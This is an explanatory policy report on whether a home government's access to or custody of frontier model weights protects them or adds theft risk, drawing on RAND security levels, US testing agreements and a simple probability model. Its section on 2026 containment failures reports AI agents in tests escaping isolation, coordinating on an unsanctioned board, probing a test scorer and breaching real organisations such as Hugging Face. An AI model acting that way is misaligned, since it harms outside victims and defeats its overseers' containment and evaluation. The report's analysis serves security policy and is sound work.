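# Whether a home government's access to frontier model weights is a security asset or a liability

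## What does it mean for a government to have access to a model's weights?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, guard the models' weights with particular care. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run, copy and alter the model. Since 2024 the US government has had agreements to test frontier models before their release, and since 2025 one of its nuclear weapons laboratories has run an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. Officials, companies and security researchers disagree about whether such arrangements protect the weights or endanger them. The government in question is usually the developer's home government, meaning that of the country where the developer has its headquarters and whose law binds it most directly.

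Part of the disagreement comes from the word "access", which can refer to an official using a chatbot or a ministry owning the developer. In this report, a government has access if it can use, test or inspect a model, with or without the weights. Custody is the narrower term for physical or technical possession of the weights, which lets the holder (the custodian) run or alter the model without the developer.

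### Why the weights are worth stealing

A language model converts text into numbers and puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them over an enormous amount of text to improve the model's predictions. After training, the weights stay fixed, and running the model means doing the arithmetic with them.

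Training a model, which sets its weights, costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, collected estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the chip that does the arithmetic) and $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These estimates are dated and newer models cost different amounts, but a thief still avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Besides the weights, RAND says a thief needs only computers to run the model on and the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker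 might be able to infer it from them.

Anyone can pay to use most of these models, but a thief who steals the weights can run the model outside the developer's control. A paying customer uses an interface that sends prompts to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. The developer can log requests, filter them, limit their number, or close the account. These measures, together with training the model to refuse some requests, are the model's safeguards. A thief runs the stolen copy on their own machines, without the developer's filters and logs, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Interfaces do leak a little information about the model. RAND's list of attacks includes distillation, which means training an imitation on the original's answers, but most of the experts RAND consulted thought the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks highly uncertain.

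The ability to run a model without its developer seeing how it is used attracts legitimate users as well as thieves. The US telecommunications agency NTIA points out that people who run a model locally need not share their data with its developer, which matters in healthcare and finance, and that the developer is then less able to monitor misuse. An intelligence agency has at least as strong a reason as a hospital to keep its questions off a company's servers.

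A copy also cannot be recalled with any confidence. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and no inspection can prove that a thief has deleted every duplicate. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Legal take-down requests help somewhat with large models because, as NTIA notes, heavy users tend to depend on commercial data centres, but a foreign state with its own data centres can ignore such requests.

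A government (or a thief) with a copy of a model's weights can use and modify that model, but does not thereby learn how to train its successor. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrasts the weights, which are a single digital artefact, with the know-how behind them, which is spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads.

### The steps of access

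Government access can be divided into five increasing levels. The table below shows what each level normally makes technically possible. A contract may forbid some of these uses, and encryption may block some that physical possession would otherwise allow.

| Step | Who can run the model | Who can inspect or alter the weights | Who can copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use through an interface | Government staff, on the developer's servers | The developer | The developer |
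| Testing before release | Government evaluators, often with fewer safeguards | The developer, unless the test terms grant more | The developer, unless the test requires a handover |
| A copy run by the developer or a cloud firm inside a classified network | Government staff with clearance | The firm's cleared staff | The firm's cleared staff, and anyone else with control of the machines |
| A copy on government hardware | Government staff, without the developer's servers | Whoever administers the hardware | Whoever administers the hardware |
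| State ownership | The state and anyone it permits | The state | The state |

The risk of theft rises most when a second copy of the weights exists outside the developer's own systems. That happens when the weights go onto a classified network, if it has not already happened during testing. The developer's control over the model weakens most when the weights move to government hardware, because the developer then depends on the government to keep its promises.

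**Ordinary use** of a model does not require the user to hold its weights. For example, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes an event at which more than 1,000 scientists from nine national laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields.

Most of the public agreements cover **testing before release**. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the office had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can see what the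 safeguards would otherwise block. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

The precedent was a pair of 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The office later renegotiated both. With Google, Microsoft, and xAI added, every major US frontier developer takes part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, although the office had no permanent legal standing.

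NIST's announcement does not specify whether developers ever hand over their weights for the tests. A developer can host a version without safeguards and give the evaluators a private login, or it can give them the weights file. The provision for classified testing suggests that a copy sometimes leaves the developer's ordinary servers. Many classified networks are air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to the internet or to any less protected network, so a model on those servers cannot be reached from inside one. But that is an inference, and the copy could still be under the developer's control.

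The office that runs these tests is also small and unstable, which matters if it is expected to keep unreleased models safe. By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its allocation is $10 million a year. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved and that staff had been asked to report informally to one of its offices.

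Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds a second route to early access. The text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

- Agencies develop a classified benchmark of the cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold on it.
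- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
- Developers and the government together select those partners, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

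The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but does not specify them. Its closing provisions state that it creates no right enforceable against the United States. A developer whose model leaked from a federal system therefore could not sue under the order and would have to rely on a contract or another law.

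The order does not contain the word "weights". Whether "access" means a login or a file depends on the framework that agencies wrote to carry out the order, which the public has not seen. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the text (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still undisclosed. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's full title calls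 the result a "de facto" licensing system, although the order disclaims creating one.

Critics have focused on the NSA's role in this. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), pointed out that an intelligence agency makes the final designation, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, with no outside check for errors, and that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. These partners also affect security, since each one that receives early access is another organisation a thief can target.

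The US military has been putting copies of AI models on its classified networks. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon agreed with seven companies to deploy their technology there. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google. Anthropic's Claude had until then been the only AI tool permitted in classified settings, but Anthropic was by then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, and Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* notes its absence from the new list. A deployment on a classified network need not put the weights in government hands. Several of the seven companies run large data centres, and a cloud firm can operate the machines and let officials use the model without giving them the file. The published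 accounts do not make clear who administers the machines in each case.

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has **a copy on government hardware**. The laboratory announced on 28 August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model on its own chips (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory for the Department of Energy, mentioned only the "o-series" in its version (NNSA, 2025). Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine for work that includes studying ageing plutonium. The director of Los Alamos called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work on a government computing resource of this kind.

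Venado can run o3 only if the weights are on the machine in some form, which makes it the clearest public case of a US government machine holding a leading developer's weights. Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI has said publicly whether the laboratory's staff can read, alter or copy them. OpenAI may have encrypted the weights so that the machine can run them but its administrators cannot extract them, or it may rely on a contract. The phrase "government copy" may also be imprecise, because a private contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the government, and the people nearest to the weights may well work for neither OpenAI nor the government.

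**State ownership** would remove the remaining limits. None of the US arrangements above transfers ownership of a model or its developer. If the state owned both, usage restrictions (contract terms that forbid a customer certain uses, even ones the model is capable of) would become internal policy, which the state could change at will. Owning the developer would also give the state access to its staff and know-how, which a copy of the weights does not provide.

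Outside the United States, the public rules mostly concern testing and inspection. Microsoft said in May 2026 that it had signed an agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute similar to its American one, Reuters reported. In the European Union, access can be compelled. Article 92 of the AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. For the big American developers, however, the Commission is a foreign regulator, not a home government. China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspecting authorities and to give them technical support (Article 19). Neither article mentions weights, though both are worded broadly enough that one could argue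 they cover them.

### Where a home government stands on RAND's scale

The danger of an extra copy depends on who might try to steal it and how well its custodian protects it. Most of the field measures both attackers and defenses on RAND's scale. RAND sorts attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each including the abilities of the tiers below it. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the highest tier a system can withstand.

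| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professional, opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
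| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would thwart most of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that tries to turn SL5 into workable rules for data centres, keeps that hedge. RAND's requirements for SL5 include a completely isolated network for all weights not in production use, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence, and eight independent layers of security. In 2024, RAND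 judged that no organisation could yet meet these requirements and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

The upper levels are also much less settled than the numbering suggests. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but diverged on the levels above. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim that a facility "meets SL4" is best read as a claim about which measures it has in place, because there is little evidence that those measures would stop a state.

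A foreign state fits on this scale at OC4 or OC5. A home government is harder to place because it can have several roles at once, as the American case shows. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, describes NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026. The memorandum makes the government a protector by directing defence, energy and intelligence officials, including the NSA director, to help industry secure its data centres and AI technology. It also makes the government a customer by directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. Such a customer has reasons to want fewer safeguards and fewer questions from the supplier. The report also warns that sensitive details about models, once concentrated in federal systems, could become a target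 for attackers.

The home government can also be the intruder. Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign nation is trying to take the weights in secret. RAND adds that developers will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil, and its list of 38 ways to get at the weights includes military takeover. A home government seldom needs such methods, because it can write the law, award or withhold contracts, and grant the clearances that a developer's staff need for classified work. RAND's security levels measure resistance to break-ins and offer little guidance on a government that can request access and penalize a developer for refusing.

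Supporters of access argue that only a state can defend the weights against other states, so the weights are safer if the home government can see, hold or own them. Opponents argue that every added custodian gives thieves another target, and that a government copy ends the developer's control over the model.

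## What is the security case for government access and custody?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. One of them, *Lock Down the Labs*, argues that American AI companies protect their models about as well as a typical start-up protects its software, and that they can keep the weights out of Chinese hands only with the government's help. Another, *The Project*, predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work).

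Others have since taken up parts of the case. In November 2024 the top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. All 12 members of the advisory body approved the report. A month later *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a partnership between AI companies and allied governments. Zelikow and Cuéllar's co-authors included Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jason Matheny, the president of RAND. On 30 November 2026 *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that Washington must stop leaving the companies' security to them as a business decision and treat it as a national responsibility.

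This literature contains four arguments: that a company cannot hold off a leading foreign state alone, that the government must know what unreleased models can do, that it must be able to use them for defence, and that no private company should have a veto over military capability. Writers tend to treat them as one, but each supports different measures, most of which fall short of custody.

### A company against a state

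The argument about theft starts from the value of the weights. Aschenbrenner expects every intelligence agency to make AI its top priority once governments grasp what AGI would mean, and he thinks China would then devote billions of dollars and thousands of people to breaking into the laboratories. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, adds that a thief could get around US export controls on advanced chips by using a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper models.

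Plenty of evidence shows that China steals American technology in general. In testimony on Chinese cyber operations, Lohn (2026) said he was less optimistic than before that China would show any ideological restraint. He described hacking as one of many tools, along with buying data from brokers and intercepting it in transit. The Cipher Brief lists recent Chinese breaches at Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies. This evidence makes an attempt to steal frontier weights likely, though it includes no known theft of them.

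The other premise is that no company could withstand a top-priority attempt to steal its weights. Aschenbrenner lists things that states, or weaker attackers, have already done, such as hacking any chosen iPhone with only its phone number and infiltrating an air-gapped nuclear weapons programme. He also cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash effort to protect them, and that getting the odds below ten per cent would more or less require a government project. The list is better evidence than one anonymous person's guess, but it includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government itself, and Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect.

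RAND gives the premise firmer support. Its 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts, six of them information security specialists from the government's national security side. It concluded that nobody could then defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. The measures it set for SL5, the level meant to withstand such a state, show why it expected companies to need help:

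- Hardware and software come only from inside the organisation or from an extremely reliable supplier.
- Everyone who enters the area with the weights does so under supervision, and guards routinely inspect devices.
- Engineers add noise and time delays, so that an eavesdropper cannot infer secrets from the way the machines behave.
- The security team searches for unknown software flaws before an attacker finds them.
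- Executives and staff who handle sensitive material get personal protection.

A rich company could buy some of this, but it cannot grant security clearances or threaten leakers with prison. Aschenbrenner also argues that private firms lack the NSA's experience with state attackers. RAND, however, describes what firms would need as "assistance", and it addressed its measures to the developers themselves. One SL5 measure calls for encryption keys that nobody can recover by an alternative route. This fits badly with a government copy because, on its face, it would rule out a spare key held by the government.

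It is harder to establish how far the companies fall short today. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 in 2024 on its own scale of 0 to 4. He reads level 3 as enough to stop a country like North Korea and level 4 as the minimum for a chance against the strongest states. The known security failures from that period are embarrassing. Someone compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details of its designs, according to the Cipher Brief. A Google employee copied company files into Apple's Notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. According to the indictment, this helped him avoid immediate detection.

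The later assessments are less specific. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, called the American approach "dangerously inadequate" and warned that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most laboratories at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. None of these assessments is an audit, and outsiders would struggle to conduct one because, as RAND acknowledges, companies cannot responsibly publish much of what they know about their own defences.

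If the companies are as exposed as Aschenbrenner says, they lack vetting, guards, intelligence about attackers and people who know how states operate. A government can supply all of these without taking a copy of the weights. The Cipher Brief recommends this kind of help, with officials briefing developers on foreign operations against them, publishing guidance on protecting unreleased models, and putting one agency in charge of supporting the sector.

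Voluntary help may not be enough, because security measures slow a company down. Aschenbrenner gives the example of measures that slow research by 10%. A single company that adopts them falls behind its rivals, although the country would gain if every company did. That is a reason for rules that bind all developers. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) considered what such rules might look like. They studied seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four approaches for AI. The ratings in the table are their judgements.

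| Approach | What makes developers comply | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A new law, with inspections, government penetration tests and penalties | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The wish to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Concern for reputation | Medium to low | Low |
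| Self-regulation with government help | Market pressure | Low | None |

None of these, as Mitch and colleagues outline them, gives the government the weights. They expect the most security from the government's power to inspect and penalise developers.

Government custody of a finished model's weights would also fail to protect the secrets that Aschenbrenner considers most urgent, which are the methods for building future models. He thinks these methods need protection years before the weights do. In 2024 he wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much without the methods used to build it. He also said that thousands of people at the companies had access to such methods and that some talked about them at parties.

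### The containment failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies' own agents gave outsiders a new reason to doubt the companies' security. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attackers had probably been its own agents, which it had been running in a cybersecurity test, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

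METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

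These episodes are evidence against the companies' ability to contain the systems they run. OpenAI's isolation failed, and the company did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim went public. These failures also matter for the security of the weights, because the upper levels of RAND's scale depend heavily on isolation and monitoring.

Stealing weights is a different kind of breach, though. An agent usually works by exchanging text with separate servers that hold the model, so an agent that escapes its test environment does not take the weights with it. A thief has to get in, reach those servers and copy out a file that RAND estimates to be terabytes in size. A company could be careless with its test environments and still guard its weights well, or the reverse.

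The incidents also do not show that a government would do better. Leicht's *Locked Down* mentions Anthropic's systems launching cyberattacks from inside the test environments of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

### Knowing what unreleased models can do

Leicht describes the model behind the Hugging Face attack as OpenAI's leading internal one. Officials who looked only at products on the market would have had no warning. A year earlier, The Cipher Brief had argued that because companies develop and use their best models out of public view, Chinese hackers might come to know more about them than American national security leaders do. The government could then learn what a model can do only when an adversary uses it against the country.

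Zelikow and colleagues want the US government to be formally responsible for judging what hostile people and governments could do with the most advanced models, and what could happen if a developer lost control of one. They argue that companies "should not grade their own homework", and that a hostile state may build models in ways no private company has tried. They also want governments to prepare for AI that speeds up its own development. Officials would need enough continuing access to the best models to decide when to take extraordinary measures to secure them.

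The case for access rests on a weak premise, that officials could make sense of what they saw. Zelikow and colleagues admit that agencies may lack the expertise to do all the work themselves, and the small size and instability of the American testing office support their point. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore recommend both more visibility into the automation of AI research and more capacity in government to understand it. They also want to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

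In most cases, none of this requires custody. Evaluators can learn a lot through a private login if they get it early enough. The June 2026 executive order only partly meets this need, because it ties voluntary early access to an upcoming release, and a company might never release a model it keeps for its own use. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* reports that some commentators criticize the order as a stepping stone to stricter regulation, while others consider a voluntary scheme too weak for the threat.

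Some tests need the weights inside a secure facility. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon cannot type classified details into a company's ordinary servers. But the developer's own cleared staff could bring in a copy, run it for the test and then remove it, so the government would provide a secure room without needing its own copy.

### Using the models for defence

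If adversaries attack with advanced AI, the government will want AI that is at least as capable for defence. Aschenbrenner wants the government to work first on countermeasures to threats that include superhuman hacking, stealthy drone swarms and biological weapons. Zelikow and colleagues compare this work to developing vaccines, which scientists often cannot do without handling the pathogen. They think that defences against dangerous AI will probably also involve advanced AI, and that the frontier companies may have to help build them.

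Despite its name, the US-China commission's recommendation would make the government a very large customer with priority over other buyers. The commission asks Congress to give the executive branch money and multiyear contracting authority for work with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wants the secretary of defence to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in federal procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation does not include holding weights or owning a developer.

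Critics of a state project think it is enough for the government to buy AI from private companies. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner on the forum LessWrong, points out that armed forces depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, and that governments buy these from private producers, often without being the largest buyer. It argues that large-scale nationalisation is costly and unnecessary for keeping national secrets. But Aschenbrenner argues that AGI will resemble nuclear weapons more than the internet, because a lead of a few months could decide a war.

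The two sides are closer on the practical arrangement than this suggests. Aschenbrenner says his project need not mean literal nationalisation and compares the likely relationship to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Boeing is a private company that designs and builds military aircraft under contract, some of which it may sell only to the government.

Government agencies need more than an ordinary login to a model when their work involves secret data. Zelikow and colleagues expect that some countermeasures will require information that only governments have, such as classified intelligence or law enforcement records, and that agencies may have to fine-tune a model, or train it further, on that information. The new weights could then contain traces of it, and no agency would want those weights back on a company's commercial servers.

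This argument supports government custody of a working copy on a classified network for particular tasks, and the agreements with Los Alamos and the Pentagon suggest that contracts can provide for that. It does not support a government claim to the developer's original weights or to every later model.

### A company's veto over military capability

Aschenbrenner's remaining argument is about who should command superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. He expects it to be the most powerful weapon in existence, and he compares leaving it to a chief executive with giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He says that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have checked governments' power for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed at their first test.

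How much of this applies now depends on how close today's models are to such a weapon. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a developer can already refuse to supply a model on the military's terms. But that dispute was over how a current product could be used, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. A refusal matters much more if only one company has the capability, or if all the companies that have it refuse.

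*Control Plane* reproduces an exchange from Dwarkesh Patel's June 2024 interview with Aschenbrenner. Patel objected that Microsoft's chief executive could already order engineers to find unknown flaws in Windows and break into the president's computer. Aschenbrenner replied that the company would be shut down. If that is right, ordinary law can restrain a dangerous company as long as the state is stronger. The case for taking a model away from its owner begins when the model would let the owner defy the state, and that such models will exist is a prediction.

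A purchase contract cannot fully remove a company's veto over government use of its model, because the company can decline to sign, decline to renew or insist on usage restrictions. To remove the veto, the government would need its own copy of the weights or a legal power to make the company serve it. This is the best argument for custody, but it has little to do with protecting the weights, since it would apply just as much if nobody could steal them.

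Opponents of government access and custody worry about the power they would give the government. Leicht accepts that the national security risks are real and that governments will tighten their hold on AI, but he fears that blind trust in the process would concentrate power in a way that entrenches itself, and would leave frontier AI with the intelligence agencies or with "capricious political appointees". Aschenbrenner writes that the government is needed "regardless of the Administration". Anyone who shares Leicht's fear will think the administration matters a great deal, because a private company's refusal is one of the few checks that does not depend on it.

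The veto argument is close to the political case for nationalisation, which the journalist Spencer Ackerman has made. Whether the state should own AI companies is a question about power and property, so evidence about espionage won't settle it. Someone can support state ownership without believing that officials guard files better than Google does.

### Protecting the weights where they are

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against state control of AI. His position is compatible with everything RAND says about foreign states, because the government can protect the weights at the developer's own site. The weights would stay on the company's machines, while officials vetted the staff, tested the defences, warned of foreign operations and perhaps guarded the buildings. Mitch and colleagues list government penetration testing and personnel vetting among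 the services that developers could use more.

Confidential computing could let officials guard a data centre without being able to copy the model weights inside. It keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, so the people who control the machine cannot simply read it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use. Aschenbrenner warns against relying on it alone, because attackers regularly get around hardware encryption by measuring side effects of the computation.

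Without such a barrier, intensive help becomes custody. Aschenbrenner told Patel that intelligence agencies should at least run the laboratories' security. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that copying the weights would be trivial for anyone with unthrottled access to them. An agency that administered the servers would have that access, regardless of how its contract described the arrangement. RAND's precautions against insiders would therefore have to cover officials too. That would mean authorising fewer people and using software that lets them work with the weights but not copy them in bulk.

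*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that setting up and securing a state project would not be easy. It draws on 12 months' work and more than 100 interviews with specialists, including intelligence professionals and people who had run state hacking campaigns. The government would need the same chips and the same kind of secure data centres as the companies, so Arnold's point about how many years those take applies to a state project too.

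Aschenbrenner's plan also differs from the custody that the US government has so far. He would move the core research team to a secure location and put every cluster that trains or runs the model behind military-grade protection, leaving no poorly guarded copy. The model on the Los Alamos supercomputer is an additional copy, and the laboratory's guards and classified network do not protect the one OpenAI still has.

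## Does a government copy make theft more likely?

If a government agency holds a copy of a model's weights in addition to the developer's, thieves have more ways to steal them. They need only one copy, so they can target whichever is easier to reach, and better security for one does not protect the other. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that weights are worth defending, but he grants that attackers have many possible ways in and need to succeed only once.

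A little probability makes the argument more exact. Let *d* be the chance that someone steals the developer's copy in a given year, and *g* the chance that someone steals the government's. Assume for now that the two are independent, meaning that a theft from one place makes a theft from the other neither more nor less likely. Both copies survive the year with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *g*), so the chance that a thief gets at least one is

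1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *g*) = *d* + *g*(1 − *d*).

The government's copy therefore adds *g*(1 − *d*) to the risk, which is more than zero whenever *g* is above zero and *d* is below one. If *d* is 0.20 and *g* is 0.05, the total risk rises from 20% to 24%. These numbers, like the others used with this model, are illustrative because nobody has published a measured value for either risk.

### How much protection would justify a copy?

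Supporters of custody answer that the government would bring guards, vetting and intelligence with it, which would make the developer's own copy safer. Say this protection lowers the developer's risk from *d* to *d′*. The total is then 1 − (1 − *d′*)(1 − *g*), and it is lower than the original *d* only if

*g* < (*d* − *d′*) / (1 − *d′*).

With *d* at 0.20 and *d′* at 0.12, the limit is 0.08 / 0.88, or about 0.09. The total risk without government involvement is 20%. A government copy with a 5% risk would lower it to about 16%, while one with a 15% risk would raise it to about 25%.

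This is a strict limit. In the example, the government has to guard its copy better than the developer guards its own, even after the government's help. For the government to hold an equally safe copy without raising the overall risk of theft, its help would have to cut the developer's risk almost in half, to about 10.6%. The limit also tightens as developers improve. If *d* is only 0.02 and the government's help halves it, the risk to the government's copy can be about 1% at most.

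Custody is therefore easiest to justify when the developer's own security is poor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged it poor, with no company yet at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The number of copies also matters. If each government copy carries a 3% risk of theft, three copies put the total risk at 19.7%, just below the starting level, and a fourth raises it to 22%.

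The table compares different arrangements, keeping *d* at 0.20 and *d′* at 0.12.

| Arrangement | Total yearly risk | Total falls below 20% if |
|---|---|---|
| Extra copy, no added protection | *d* + *g*(1 − *d*) | Never |
| Extra copy with added protection, independent thefts | 1 − (1 − *d′*)(1 − *g*) | *g* is below about 0.09 |
| Extra copy with added protection, where any attack that takes the safer copy also takes the other | The larger of *d′* and *g* | *g* is below 0.20 |
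| Government copy replaces the developer's | *g* | *g* is below 0.20 |
| Added protection, no government copy | *d′* | Always |

In practice, the two copies' risks of theft are unlikely to be independent, because the developer and the government may use the same chip makers, cloud firms and cleared engineers. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software and used it to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. For fixed values of *d′* and *g*, this overlap lowers the chance of losing at least one copy. Some attacks that would work against the government would have worked against the developer anyway, so the government's copy adds less risk.

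But sharing suppliers or staff may well raise *d′* and *g* themselves. A foreign intelligence service will spend more on recruiting an engineer who can reach both sites than one who can reach only one. If the sites were connected, someone who had broken into the government's could also move on to the developer's. That intruder would already have this model's weights but could then look for the next model and the methods behind it, and the formula does not count those further losses.

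A second copy of the weights gives an attacker another target, even if the two copies rely on different suppliers. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two encryption devices in series, from different makers, on the links between sites. An attacker has to defeat both, so if each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1%. With two copies of the weights, the attacker has to defeat the protection on only one.

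If the government's copy replaced the developer's, theft would become less likely as long as the government guarded the weights better than the developer had. This is closer to what Aschenbrenner proposes, since he wants no poorly guarded copy left anywhere. But a developer without its weights cannot serve its customers, so the government's machines would have to serve them, and *g* would then include all the risks of running a commercial service.

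The last row of the table weakens the case for custody the most. If the government can give the same protection without taking a copy, the total is 12%, and a copy can only raise it. Most of the help discussed earlier needs no copy. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. The ten priorities they ranked highest include deterring theft by states, sharing information about threats and investing jointly in security, but not a government copy. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that intelligence agencies stage attacks on developers' infrastructure to test it.

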